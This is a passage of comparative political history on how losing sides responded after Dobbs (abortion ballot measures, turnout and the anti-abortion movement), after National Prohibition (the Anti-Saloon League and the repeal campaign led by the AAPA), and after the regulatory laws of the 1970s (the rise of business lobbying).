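| November 2024 | Arizona, Colorado, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New York | Florida, Nebraska (two measures), South Dakota |
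| November 2026 | Missouri, Nevada, Virginia | Idaho |

Less than six weeks after the ruling, traditionally Republican Kansas voted by a large margin against removing abortion protections from its constitution. That November, Kentucky rejected another anti-abortion measure, and Montana rejected a measure on infants "born alive" that did not directly restrict abortion. California, Michigan and Vermont approved new abortion protections the same month.

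In August 2023, Ohio voters rejected a proposal to make the state constitution harder to amend, which many people saw as an attempt to block an abortion amendment. In November they approved that amendment by 56.6 to 43.4 percent (Daily Kos, *Ohio turnout data suggests abortion rights are the most potent mobilizing force*, 2023). According to Staggenborg, the campaign had collected signatures at 200,000 homes and made more than 700,000 telephone calls.

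Abortion-rights supporters' winning streak on ballot measures ended in 2024, when they lost in Florida, South Dakota and Nebraska. Florida's amendment received 57 percent of the vote but needed 60, according to WHEC's *Abortion rights ballot measures pass in 7 states, fail in 3 others* (2024). Republican governor Ron DeSantis had steered party money to the opposition, and his administration campaigned against the measure and threatened television stations that ran an advertisement for it. South Dakota voters rejected an abortion-rights measure. Nebraska voters rejected an amendment protecting abortion until viability and approved another limiting it to the first three months, with exceptions. Abortion-rights measures passed in Colorado with about 62 percent of the vote and in Nevada with about 64.

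In 2026, Virginia approved a right to reproductive freedom with about 62 percent of the vote, and Nevada approved its amendment with about 63 percent, the second approval that state law requires. Missouri voters rejected a Republican proposal to undo the protections they had approved in 2024, with about 56 percent opposed. In Idaho, a proposal to legalize abortion failed with 44 percent. These figures are unofficial and come from The Rio Times' *Voters Back Abortion Rights, Veto Trump Map* (2026).

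Only some of these victories changed what a patient could do. The Missouri and Arizona measures of 2024 overrode existing restrictions, and Michigan's settled a dispute over whether abortion was legal there. A court had already suspended Ohio's ban. Most of the others wrote existing rights into state constitutions to protect them from future legislatures.

### Registration, turnout and votes

The ruling immediately affected who registered to vote. In *The Political Ramifications of Judicial Institutions*, Sommers, Rappel-Kroyzer and colleagues (2023) used North Carolina's unusually detailed voter records in an interrupted time series, which tests whether registration departed from its earlier trend when the ruling came. Women and Democrats became more likely to register after the ruling, and the gap between women and men did not widen in the same way in the midterm years of 2014 and 2018.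 Catalist's *Kansas Win Mirrors Increased Democratic Engagement in Several Key States* (2022) describes a similar but weaker pattern in states with competitive Senate races, and a much steeper change in Kansas, where abortion was about to be on the ballot.

It is less certain whether these people kept voting. *All eyes on Kansas* (Amos and Middlewood, 2024) uses precinct results and individual voting histories to show that the August referendum drew more women, young people and first-time voters than a normal primary. The same groups were more likely to skip the November election that year.

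*Abortion ballot measures affect election outcomes* (Gardner, McCrary and Spencer, 2025), the broadest test, compares county votes for the House of Representatives in 2022 with those in 2010 and 2014, the previous midterms under a Democratic president. Turnout was 7 percentage points higher in 2022, but it rose about as much in states where abortion rights were safe as in states that had banned abortion. The Republican margin fell by 3.4 points nationally, but that drop disappeared after controls for population and economic conditions. In the five states with abortion measures on the November ballot, the margin fell by 4.8 points more than it did nationally.

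Because turnout rose no faster in those five states, the measures probably worked by changing how people voted or who voted. Five states is a small sample, but the result held when the researchers left out each state in turn. Abortion has a larger role in survey research. In *Persuadable voters decided the 2022 midterm*, Kann, Ebanks and colleagues (2024) found that it significantly influenced how people voted for the House. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully because voters who call abortion important may have already intended to vote Democratic.

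Support for abortion rights also didn't transfer reliably to Democratic candidates. In 2022 the abortion rights side of every ballot measure outpolled the leading Democrat on the same ballot, according to Good Morning America's *Abortion-rights ballot measures may not help Democrats as much as they think* (2024). Two years later, seven states approved abortion rights measures on the day Donald Trump won back the presidency. During that campaign, abortion became a higher priority almost entirely among voters who already called themselves Democrats.

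### Abortion opponents after their victory

Abortion opponents had shared the goal of overturning *Roe*, but once they achieved it, they disagreed about what to pursue next. According to Staggenborg, many at the March for Life in January 2023 wanted to concentrate on state bans. Others hoped to stop patients from travelling between states for abortions or to eliminate abortion pills, and some wanted a more generous welfare system for families. Trump, the movement's most powerful ally, did not clearly back a national ban and insisted that abortion was best left to the states.

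Anti-abortion groups also disagree about whether to punish women who have abortions. Established groups have generally opposed prosecuting them, but "abolitionists" want the law to treat them as murderers. One abolitionist group, Abolish Abortion Texas, sponsored the state Republican Party's 2026 convention, according to *Demand for Abortion Funding Has Doubled Since Dobbs* (2026) in Abortion, Every Day, a newsletter that supports abortion rights.

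By 2025 abortion pills had become the main target of abortion opponents. A patient can consult a clinician online and receive the pills by post, so closing every clinic in a state does not stop abortions. NPR's *Despite state bans and restrictions, the number of abortions in the U.S.* (2026) describes several lawsuits and a bill in Congress that would make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) end the mailing of mifepristone, one of the two drugs used. Christian Today's *Over a million abortions took place in the US last year* (2026) quotes Michael New, a scholar at the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, who told The Christian Post that stopping these abortions should be a "top priority."

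Republican politicians have been less willing to act. Trump said in his 2024 campaign that he would not reverse the rules on mailed pills. His health secretary promised a review in May 2025, but almost a year later the administration had announced neither a result nor a timetable. LifeSiteNews, an anti-abortion outlet, complained about this in *Guttmacher Institute claims abortion numbers increased in US last year* (2026). In July 2026 Republicans in Congress let a one-year ban on Medicaid payments to Planned Parenthood expire. Students for Life, an anti-abortion group, responded by giving all of Congress an "F."

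Anti-abortion activists do not appear to have demobilized. They funded campaigns against ballot measures, went to court over pills, and kept pressing states for new restrictions. In Ohio, conservatives are seeking a vote to repeal the 2023 amendment. Donations may still have fallen. Comparing the tax returns of SBA Pro-Life America, the National Right to Life Committee and similar groups for several years before and after 2022 would be a better test than counting their campaigns. The visible changes are that activists have divided over goals and moved from overturning *Roe* to restricting pills. Effort fell most clearly among their elected allies, who had reason to think the issue was losing them votes.

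### What changed and what did not

*Dobbs* still stands, and there is still no national right to abortion. In June 2025, 12 states were enforcing bans at all stages of pregnancy and four had bans starting at about six weeks, according to Alabama Daily News' *The number of abortions kept rising in 2024 because of telehealth prescriptions* (2025). North Dakota added another total ban that November. The state constitutional amendments protect people in the states that passed them but don't help residents of Texas or Louisiana who cannot travel elsewhere.

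Even so, more abortions take place in the United States than before the ruling. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion access, counted 1.126 million in 2025, 21 percent more than in 2020, the year of its last full national count before *Dobbs* (OSV News, *US saw more than 1.12 million abortions in 2025*, 2026). Steupert (2026), writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, accepts a nearly identical total in *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025*.

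The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) puts the average number of abortions per month at 77,560 in 2022, 85,780 in 2023, 92,400 in 2024 and 93,900 in 2025. The series begins only two months before *Dobbs*, so it cannot show how much of the rise continued an earlier trend. The organization had to estimate 22 percent of the abortions in its 2025 total, compared with 11 percent before then.

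Much of the growth came from online prescriptions, which rose from 5 percent of all abortions in April 2022 to 29 percent in December 2025. This was possible because in 2023 the FDA under President Joe Biden allowed clinicians to prescribe mifepristone without meeting the patient, and several states passed "shield laws" to protect clinicians who mail pills to places with bans. By the end of 2025 these clinicians were providing almost 15,000 abortions a month. Louisiana, which bans abortion, had about 2,500 abortions in 2023 and more than 9,000 in 2025.

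Travel also made up for some of the lost access. About 62,000 residents of states with total bans went elsewhere for an abortion in 2025, down from 74,000 the year before but still more than double the usual number before *Dobbs*. The national total does not rule out an effect from the bans. According to New, birth records are evidence that the bans prevented thousands of abortions, and the counts do not include people who wanted an abortion and failed to get one.

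### Why the response was faster than in 1973

*Dobbs*'s opponents won a statewide vote in under six weeks and had secured abortion protections in several state constitutions by the end of 2022. It had taken *Roe*'s opponents seven years to build their main organizations and almost half a century to overturn the ruling.

Existing organizations are part of the reason. Abortion funds had operated for decades and spent several years preparing for the end of *Roe*, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *On Dobbs Anniversary, Donors Must Take the Long View*. The leaked draft gave everyone another seven weeks' notice. *Roe*'s opponents also had an organization, the Catholic Church and its national network, but they lacked warning. Existing organizations therefore can't account for the whole difference.

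The ruling itself probably mattered more. *Roe* set one rule for the whole country, which no state vote could override. Michigan voters defeated an abortion referendum in 1972, but two months later *Roe* left them unable to block legal abortion at the ballot box. *Dobbs* returned the decision to the states, so its opponents could recover part of what they had lost without winning over Congress or the Court. They could also bypass a hostile legislature in states where citizens can propose amendments, though Texas is not one of them.

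Ballot measures are useful only to a side that can win them. In a March 2026 Pew poll cited in The New Republic's *3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot Vote to Increase* (2026), 60 percent of Americans said abortion should be legal in most or all cases and 38 percent said it should be illegal. *Dobbs* may have added to that majority. *Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes* surveyed people before and after the ruling, and 22 percent said they had moved towards supporting legal abortion, while 7 percent said they had moved away. A national majority does not help in states where most voters disagree with it, such as Idaho and South Dakota.

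Restoring a national right would take a new federal law or a different Supreme Court, a task like the one *Roe*'s opponents faced in 1973. Staggenborg doubts that abortion rights groups can stay mobilized for as long as their opponents did. Some Kansas voters turned out in August 2022 but skipped the November election, which is one reason to share that doubt.

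## National Prohibition, 1919 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. The states ratified it in January 1919, and the ban began a year later. Congress enforced it through the Volstead Act, which applied to any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol and so covered beer and wine as well as spirits. In December 1933 the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth, the only constitutional amendment ever repealed.

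Prohibition looked much more secure than *Roe*, which five justices could overturn, but it lasted less than a third as long. Repeal required a new amendment, so any 13 of the 48 states could block it. In 1920 the 13 least populous states had five million people in total, fewer than New York City. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) quotes several opponents of the ban who had given up on repeal. The defence lawyer Clarence Darrow thought it "well-nigh inconceivable." Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union federation, called it "utterly hopeless."

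### The Anti-Saloon League after 1919

The Anti-Saloon League was the most powerful group on the winning side. It drew its support from Protestant churches and had campaigned against alcohol since 1893. Its supporters voted for "dry" (pro-prohibition) candidates regardless of party. A small bloc of these voters could decide a close race, so politicians tried not to offend the League. In the last stage of its campaign for the amendment, the League had an annual budget of about $2.5 million.

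Westerville Library's *Post-Ratification* describes a growing rift among the League's leaders over what to do after their victory. Wayne Wheeler, its lawyer and lobbyist in Washington, wanted to press officials to enforce the law, just as the League had pressed legislators to pass it. Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing house, wanted to teach the public about the dangers of alcohol so that people would choose not to drink. Wheeler remained the League's dominant figure in Washington until he died in 1927. According to Time's *To Make a Better Country*, the League then compromised by keeping its superintendent, warning politicians that it would fund only drys, and giving Cherrington a new post in charge of publicity, education and research.

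The League stayed politically active in these years. In 1926 James Wadsworth, a Republican senator from New York and an outspoken critic of Prohibition, ran for re-election against a Democrat who opposed it just as strongly. The League and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) ran a third candidate to punish him. This candidate took 232,000 votes, mostly from Republican areas, and Wadsworth lost by 116,000. Two years later, voters elected a Congress with more supporters of Prohibition than any before it. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty for breaking the Volstead Act to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

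The best evidence of the dry movement's decline is that its societies were losing members by the end of the 1920s. Kyvig suggests complacency, changed attitudes and several scandals among their leaders as possible reasons. Only complacency fits the usual story of winners who relax. Members who left because the law seemed to be failing had changed sides or were starting to. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had given the League at least $350,000, announced his support for repeal in 1932.

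The League's income after 1919 is harder to follow. A 1925 law required political groups to report their finances to Congress, but the League refused, saying it wasn't political. Its opponents did report, so the public record covers the losing side much better than the winning side.

The League kept its influence over politicians longer than its influence over the public. In 1928 it could still fill Congress with drys while voters in several states were turning against the ban. Cherrington may have been right that the League needed to keep persuading people after it won, although nobody knows whether an advertising campaign would have worked.

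### The brewers and distillers give up

Brewers and distillers did not lead the campaign for repeal, and most of them stopped fighting almost as soon as the Prohibition amendment passed. If concentrated costs give losers an advantage in organizing, the liquor industry should have led the campaign, because it lost more from Prohibition than anyone else.

Brewers and distillers had resisted hard before 1919, though not well. They were business rivals, and some brewers expected a ban on spirits to help them sell beer. In 1916 and 1917 brewers pleaded no contest to charges of corruptly influencing elections in Texas and Pennsylvania. They had also financed the German-American Alliance, which the public regarded as disloyal during the war. After losing in Congress, the states and the Supreme Court, companies either closed or switched to products such as soft drinks, ice cream and malt extract.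 Kyvig found that they believed a constitutional amendment was impossible to overturn.

The unions had similar problems. Brewery workers and bartenders lost their jobs, and their unions lost the members and dues they needed for a campaign. The AFL asked Congress to allow beer with 2.75 percent alcohol but was reluctant to go further because some of its member unions had supported Prohibition.

This fits Zald and Useem's idea that a crushing victory can leave opponents without hope. It also suggests that the argument about concentrated costs applies only when the losers still exist and have money to spend. Prohibition closed the businesses that would have paid for the opposition. A law that only reduced their profits might have left them with a reason to fight it and the money to do so.

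### A new opposition

The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA), which eventually led the repeal campaign, began outside the liquor industry. William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, founded it in November 1918 with a few friends from his lunch group. He had no financial interest in alcohol, but he believed that the Constitution left matters like alcohol to the states and that the federal government was becoming too powerful. The AAPA's enemies called it a front for the brewers, although it at first refused money from people in the liquor trade and from 1923 limited them to 5 percent of its income.

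For several years the AAPA achieved little. Stayton predicted two million members by the 1922 elections, but that November he reported 457,000. By 1926 the AAPA claimed 726,000. Ordinary members were supposed to pay $1 a year, yet the national and state offices together collected only about $800,000 in five years. 400,000 paying members would have brought in that much in two years. So either the membership figures were inflated or most of the people on the rolls had never paid.

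The association also couldn't copy the League's electoral methods. It endorsed 249 candidates for Congress in 1922 and 169 in 1924, and some of them publicly rejected its support. Stayton increasingly looked for members with money and social standing. When he heard in 1930 that his staff planned to recruit from lists of car owners, he said the plan made him feel ill, because car owners drove around at weekends in their shirtsleeves.

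Opponents had more success in the states. Most states had passed their own enforcement laws, and state police did much of the enforcement. In 1923 New York's legislature repealed the state's enforcement act, and Governor Al Smith signed the repeal after a month of hesitation. The federal ban still applied in New York, but federal agents had to enforce it with less help. The AAPA had lobbied for the repeal, and Smith became a hero to its members.

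The AAPA changed when a group of very wealthy men became active in it. Irénée and Lammot du Pont, of the chemical and explosives company, and John Raskob, a senior executive at General Motors, had each paid a dollar to join in 1922, but they began giving substantial sums only in the middle of the decade. Pierre du Pont, the eldest brother and a former president of both companies, made his first contribution in November 1925. Wadsworth, a critic whom the League had unseated from the Senate, became a full-time campaigner for the AAPA and by his own count gave 131 speeches for it over seven years.

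In January 1928 these men took control of the association from Stayton. Pierre du Pont chaired a small executive committee modelled on the ones that ran Du Pont and General Motors. The committee hired a president at $25,000 a year and set up a research department with an initial budget of $100,000 a year. From 1928 to 1933 the AAPA spent an average of about $450,000 a year, and it spent $818,137 in 1930, its peak year for income. Its total income over those six years was still only about as much as the League had spent in a single year at the end of its campaign for the amendment.

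Most of the AAPA's money came from rich donors. According to Kyvig, seven men, including the three du Ponts and Raskob, provided almost 29 percent of its income between 1928 and 1932. In 1929 its directors supplied 65 percent. Gifts of under $100 made up 53 percent of its income in 1926, but only 14 percent in 1932. Still, more than nine in ten donations were small, and on average about 10,000 people gave each year. The League had also drawn its money from a few rich donors and thousands of small ones.

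Many of these new opponents had not been on the losing side in 1919. Pierre du Pont remembered approving of the amendment, partly because drinking was dangerous in explosives factories. He changed his mind after asking about its effects. The federal Prohibition Commissioner told him that the whole country was dry except Detroit, but his plant managers wrote about bootlegging and worsening conditions. Henry Joy, a retired president of the Packard Motor Company, had given money to the Anti-Saloon League. He began to support the AAPA around 1925, and his donations rose after federal agents twice searched his boathouse for beer.

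Dighe's *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist* describes a similar shift among American business people. Most had quietly approved of Prohibition, and many later fought for repeal. The original losers mostly gave up, and former supporters and bystanders replaced them after seeing how the law worked, so "loser countermobilization" describes this opposition poorly.

### Women, lawyers and unions

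The AAPA's leaders had seen other repeal groups as competitors, but after 1928 they encouraged some of them. The largest was the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. Pauline Sabin, a Republican fundraiser, founded it in May 1929 with 23 other women. She too had once supported the amendment, hoping it would protect her two sons. She decided to organize after listening to Ella Boole, the WCTU's president, tell a congressional hearing, "I represent the women of America!"

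Politicians had assumed that women, who gained the vote nationally in 1920, would defend Prohibition almost as a bloc. Sabin's group claimed 100,000 members within a year, 300,000 by April 1931 and 1.5 million by the end of 1933. Kyvig thinks these figures are somewhat exaggerated, but the group was probably larger than the WCTU by 1931. The AAPA paid for the group's office for about a month, after which the group relied on its members' donations. Drys said that rich men had sent their wives to campaign for repeal. Sabin's husband was the AAPA's treasurer, but he was a Democrat, and she had spent years working for the Republicans.

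Other groups made it harder to dismiss repeal as a movement of drinkers and millionaires. The Voluntary Committee of Lawyers formed in New York, and the Crusaders recruited young men. The AFL, with around four million members, had worked with the AAPA since 1924 to legalize beer. In 1932 the AAPA, the women's group, the lawyers, the Crusaders and a hotel association formed the United Repeal Council to lobby both parties' conventions.

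### From the 1928 election to the Twenty-first Amendment

Prohibition had divided both parties until 1928. That year the Republicans nominated Herbert Hoover, who defended the ban, and the Democrats nominated Al Smith, who wanted to return control of liquor to the states. The Democratic platform still promised enforcement, but Smith made Raskob chairman of the party's national committee. Raskob had voted Republican in 1924 and had never worked in politics. He gave $530,000 to Smith's campaign, more than the AAPA spent in an average year.

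Smith lost to Hoover, with 41 percent of the vote to Hoover's 58. Most historians think prosperity would have defeated any Democrat, but many people at the time took the result as an endorsement of Prohibition. Wets won only 19 of the 56 congressional races in which the AAPA had intervened. "In 1928 we were licked," its president said. But Raskob remained in charge of the Democratic Party's headquarters for the next four years.

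The AAPA used those years to publicize the law's failures. Its research department distributed more than 1.1 million copies of 13 pamphlets, which newspapers often reported as news. In January 1931, a commission appointed by Hoover inadvertently helped the campaign. The summary of its report opposed repeal, and Hoover publicized this, but the full report described increased drinking, corruption and overloaded courts, and several members thought the amendment needed revision.

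In 1932 the parties finally took sharply different positions on Prohibition. The Democrats endorsed repeal, although their nominee, Franklin Roosevelt, had resisted committing to it. The Republicans would not go that far. Sabin's organization supported Roosevelt, who won easily during the Great Depression.

Congress then proposed the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933. The Constitution lets Congress choose whether state legislatures or specially called state conventions ratify an amendment, and Congress chose conventions for the first time. Voters could elect delegates who supported or opposed repeal, which made each election close to a referendum. Voters had no such say over the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919. Ohio voters rejected it in a referendum after their legislature had ratified it, but the Supreme Court ruled that the vote did not count.

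Conventions also bypassed the state legislators whom the League had spent decades learning to influence. In March 1933, while the states were still arranging their conventions, Roosevelt signed a law allowing beer with 3.2 percent alcohol. Thirty-seven states voted that year, and repeal won by a landslide. On December 5 the thirty-sixth state ratified the amendment, which was enough to end the national ban.

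### Explanations of repeal

Poor enforcement is the most common explanation, and plenty of evidence supports it. Between 1920 and 1928 the federal government dismissed nearly 1,300 employees of its prohibition service for misconduct. Criminal cases in federal courts rose from 20,432 in 1916 to 85,328 in 1929, when almost two-thirds of them were Prohibition cases. By 1930 federal prisons held nearly twice as many people as their capacity. The AAPA estimated that enforcement had killed about 1,000 civilians and officers, while the government admitted to 286 deaths.

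But the ban also did some of what its supporters had promised. Later estimates suggest that alcohol consumption fell by 30 to 50 percent, and deaths from cirrhosis among men fell from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929. The AAPA avoided this comparison in its pamphlet on drinking. As Kyvig notes, the pamphlet concentrated on the years after 1920, when most measures were rising from a very low point.

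Failed enforcement doesn't explain repeal either, because a government can stop enforcing a law without repealing it. Several prominent critics of Prohibition recommended this in the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that southern states had long ignored the constitutional amendments that protected Black Americans' rights. Without a campaign for repeal, Prohibition might have remained law in the same way, enforced strictly in some states and hardly at all in others.

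Crime played a similar role. Repeal groups blamed Prohibition for a crime wave, but local police records from the period are too poor to show whether there was one, and organized crime existed before and after the ban. The belief that Prohibition caused crime probably mattered more politically than the crime rate. Corruption and shootings by federal agents were easier to document, and they turned some people, including Joy, against the law.

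The Great Depression is a better explanation of the timing. It cannot have started the movement for repeal, because opinion was shifting before the stock market crash of October 1929. In November 1928, 62.6 percent of Massachusetts voters supported asking Congress to begin repeal, although only 50.2 percent voted for Smith. In April 1929, 63.3 percent of Wisconsin voters supported repealing their state's enforcement law. The *Literary Digest*, a magazine, also ran two large postal polls:

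| Preferred policy | 1922 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the existing law | 38.6% | 30.5% |
| Allow beer and wine | 40.8% | 29.1% |
| Repeal the amendment | 20.6% | 40.4% |

The second poll came a few months after the crash, before the worst of the Depression. Neither poll used a random sample, so the change between them is more useful than the exact figures. Even in 1930, fewer than half of respondents wanted full repeal, far less support than an amendment seemed to need.

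The Depression's main effect was to change who held power. It discredited the Republicans just after they had tied themselves to Prohibition, and it brought in a party that had promised repeal. It also weakened the repeal organizations. The number of small donors to the AAPA fell from 21,588 in 1930 to 3,495 in 1933, the year it won, so growing effort by the side that lost in 1919 cannot be the main reason that repeal came in 1933 rather than 1930.

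The Depression also made the lost tax revenue more important. In May 1929 the AAPA had calculated the annual cost of Prohibition as

*$36 million for enforcement + $850 million in lost federal liquor taxes + $50 million in lost state and local taxes = $936 million.*

That was more than the $883 million the federal government collected in individual income tax in 1928. The estimate was probably too high, because it combined 1918 tax rates with 1910–14 drinking levels, and higher taxes would have discouraged some drinking. But it reached a very large newspaper audience and became more persuasive once governments were short of money.

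Fletcher Dobyns, a lawyer and prohibitionist, argued in 1940 that a small group of rich men manipulated the country into repeal so that a liquor tax on the masses would replace their income taxes. Irénée du Pont did complain in the 1920s that companies were paying taxes that should have fallen on liquor. Kyvig replies that such men worried at least as much about federal power and respect for the law. His evidence includes private letters as well as speeches, which makes it more convincing, although people may hide a selfish motive even from their friends. The larger problem with Dobyns's theory is that the donors, whatever their motives, could not have made voters in 37 states elect the delegates who approved repeal.

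Other historians have treated repeal as almost inevitable. Richard Hofstadter saw Prohibition as a rural Protestant reaction against immigrants and city life, and Andrew Sinclair described its end as the victory of the city over the country. Newberry Library teaching material draws on the work of Lisa McGirr, who emphasizes that selective enforcement helped turn urban voters against the law. Canada offers some support for the view that such bans were hard to sustain, since most of its provinces had replaced prohibition with government-controlled sales by the end of the 1920s. But the provinces could do this by ordinary legislation, while the United States had to amend its Constitution, and 13 small states could still block an amendment even as cities grew.

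### What organization added

Kyvig argues that it took leaders to turn unhappiness with the law into repeal. People who broke the law did so privately, and bootleggers, the only organized lawbreakers, profited from the ban. The AAPA and its allies made repeal seem possible, supplied the arguments against Prohibition and linked the cause to the Democratic Party.

Kyvig's book is biased towards this conclusion because it concentrates on the leaders of the repeal movement and relies heavily on their papers, including Pierre du Pont's files. Schrad (2007) complains more broadly that histories of repeal tend to pay little attention to why the country adopted Prohibition. Kyvig does begin with its adoption, but he can say much more about what the leaders thought than about why ordinary voters changed their minds.

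Some of his own evidence suggests that the AAPA did not cause the change in opinion. The group did not take a leading role in the eight state referendums of 1926, when New York voted by more than three to one to allow stronger drinks and Montana repealed its enforcement law. In 1928 it campaigned in Massachusetts but did little in Montana, where voters refused to restore the enforcement law, or in North Dakota, where 48 percent voted to remove prohibition from the state constitution.

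The Democrats' commitment to repeal is harder to explain without the AAPA. If Prohibition had still divided both parties in 1932, the Depression would have given power to a Democratic Party with no such commitment. Congress might then have left the amendment in place and only legalized beer, which needed a simple majority and would have satisfied many unions and drinkers. Raskob's four years as party chairman made that less likely. The AAPA was also lucky, because nobody could have known when Raskob took over the Democratic National Committee in 1928 that the party would win a landslide four years later.

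The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment disbanded on December 5, 1933, the day repeal took effect. Prohibition supporters kept bans in some states, and Mississippi repealed the last statewide one in 1966. But they never came close to restoring national Prohibition, even though the main organization that had defeated them no longer existed.

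## American business after the consumer and environmental laws of 1966 to 1976

Unlike Prohibition, the consumer and environmental laws that Congress passed between 1966 and 1976 left the companies they regulated open and able to pay for opposition. The main laws were:

| Year | Law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Federal safety standards for cars |
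| 1968 | Truth in Lending Act | Lenders must disclose the cost of credit |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act | National limits on air pollution, which the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced |
| 1970 | Occupational Safety and Health Act | A new agency, OSHA, to regulate workplace safety |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Permits for discharging pollution |
| 1972 | Consumer Product Safety Act | A commission with power to ban dangerous products |
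| 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | EPA authority over industrial chemicals |

An article in *The American Prospect* (1992) describes the growth of business regulation under Richard Nixon as the largest since Woodrow Wilson's presidency. The best-known winner was Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had fought General Motors over car safety. In June 1971, *Esquire* put him on its cover as a possible president.

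### Why companies came to Washington

American companies had long been wary of politics, according to *The Business Of America is Lobbying* (Drutman, 2012). Few had a Washington office before the mid-1970s, and their managers mostly stayed out of politics except to shout "Stop!", as Drutman puts it in a later essay. They relied on personal ties to a few powerful members of Congress.

The new laws gave businesses a reason to change, because the EPA and OSHA wrote rules for almost every manufacturer, while older regulators had often overseen a single industry, such as railroads or airlines. Patashnik also treats the wider federal role as a cause of the business countermobilization.

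Lobbyists' old ties in Congress became less useful in the 1970s, when reformers took power from committee chairmen and spread it among subcommittees. Time's 1978 report *The Swarming Lobbyists* describes a railroad lobbyist who had got favourable clauses into bills through his friendship with one chairman. After the reforms, lobbyists had to study hundreds of members individually, which required staff.

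The economy was also getting worse. Financial History (2017) lists the recession of 1970, the energy crisis and high inflation among the reasons business leaders felt under attack. A company losing money to foreign competitors might have gone to Washington even if Congress had passed no pollution laws. Other groups were also lobbying there. By 1978, 50 unions had their own offices in the capital, and 14 organizations lobbied for the elderly. "Everybody in America has a lobby," the Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, complained. So some of the growth in business lobbying was part of a general move to Washington, not a reaction to defeat.

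### Checking the figures

According to figures often repeated in histories of the period, the number of companies with Washington offices rose from 100 in 1968 to over 500 in 1978, the number with registered lobbyists rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982, and the number of corporate political action committees rose from under 300 in 1976 to over 1,200 by mid-1980.

Time printed the office figures in 1978 without giving a source. They are round numbers and probably estimates, although individual companies did expand their Washington staffs a great deal. Ford had three representatives there in the early 1960s and 40 full-time staff by 1978.

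The registration figures are less reliable. The American Prospect's 1992 article gives them as 175 and 2,445 but applies them to lobbyists instead of companies. Registrations also undercounted lobbyists, because most ignored the 1946 law that required them to register. Fewer than 2,000 had registered in 1978, when Time estimated that there were about 15,000 lobbyists. An increase in registrations could therefore reflect better compliance as well as more lobbying.

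Political action committees (PACs) have an official count. A corporate PAC collects voluntary donations, mainly from executives and shareholders, and gives limited sums to candidates, unlike the super PACs that AI companies now fund. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lists these totals:

| Date | Corporate PACs | Labor PACs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1974 | 89 | 201 |
| November 1975 | 139 | 226 |
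| May 1976 | 294 | 246 |
| December 1978 | 785 | 217 |
| July 1980 | 1,107 | 255 |
| December 1980 | 1,206 | 297 |
| December 1988 | 1,816 | 354 |
| January 2005 | 1,622 | 306 |

The popular figure for 1980 is about six months early, but the number of corporate PACs did grow. Part of the growth came from a change in the law. In November 1975 the FEC told Sun Oil that it could pay its PAC's running costs from company funds and ask employees for donations. The number of corporate PACs more than doubled in the next six months. Congress rewrote the rules in May 1976. Unions already had many PACs, so they had less to gain from clearer rules.

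Existing trade associations moved to Washington, but there is less evidence that companies founded many new ones. A 1983 Washington Post count found that the share of national nonprofit associations with headquarters in the city rose from 19 percent in 1971 to 29 percent in 1981. Spending estimates are too inconsistent to show whether lobbying grew. Time estimated in 1978 that lobbyists spent $1 billion a year on influencing Washington, while an estimate for 1983 that Drutman cites is $200 million.

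These series show that business effort rose sharply in the 1970s, but none begins before 1966, so they don't show how fast it had been rising before the laws.

### The Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce

The Business Roundtable, which corporate leaders formed in 1972, was the most important new organization. Its members were the heads of nearly 200 of the largest companies, including General Motors, AT&T and DuPont. A policy committee met each month in New York to agree on positions, and the executives then lobbied in person, which many of them had previously thought beneath them. One lobbyist told Time that members of Congress were impressed when the head of a corporation came to see them.

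The Roundtable fit Olson's theory of collective action, since each member had a large stake and the group was small enough for members to notice who wasn't contributing. But some of its allies thought it was timid. Paul Weyrich, the New Right organizer, called it "the most ineffectual lobby in Washington" because it compromised too early.

The US Chamber of Commerce was much older and had a much wider base, with 68,000 companies and 2,500 local affiliates in 1978. Four of its lobbyists followed bills in Congress and, before an important vote, alerted 1,200 local committees, whose roughly 100,000 members wrote, telegraphed and telephoned Congress. Another 50 staff in regional offices looked for people with personal influence over a legislator, such as large donors, college classmates or former law partners. The Chamber took sides on 61 issues in 1977 and, by its own count, won on 63 percent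 of them, although Democrats controlled Congress.

### The Powell memorandum

Many writers trace the business response to a confidential memorandum that Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer, sent on August 23, 1971, to Eugene Sydnor, who chaired the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's education committee. Nixon nominated Powell to the Supreme Court within two months. Powell wrote that the American economic system was "under broad attack" and named Ralph Nader as perhaps its most effective critic. He wanted the Chamber to monitor television, recruit sympathetic scholars and defend business in court.

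David Sirota and Jared Maher argue in The American Prospect (2025) that the memo was influential. In March 1973 the Chamber held a three-day meeting at Disney World for its "Task Force on the Powell Memorandum," which set up groups on education, communications, political action and the courts. A permanent committee followed, and at its November 1974 meeting, executives from General Motors and CBS met with representatives of the Roundtable and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. The head of the Ad Council, which produces public service advertising, described plans for a campaign on the merits of the economic system. The campaign eventually distributed at least 14 million booklets illustrated with *Peanuts* characters.

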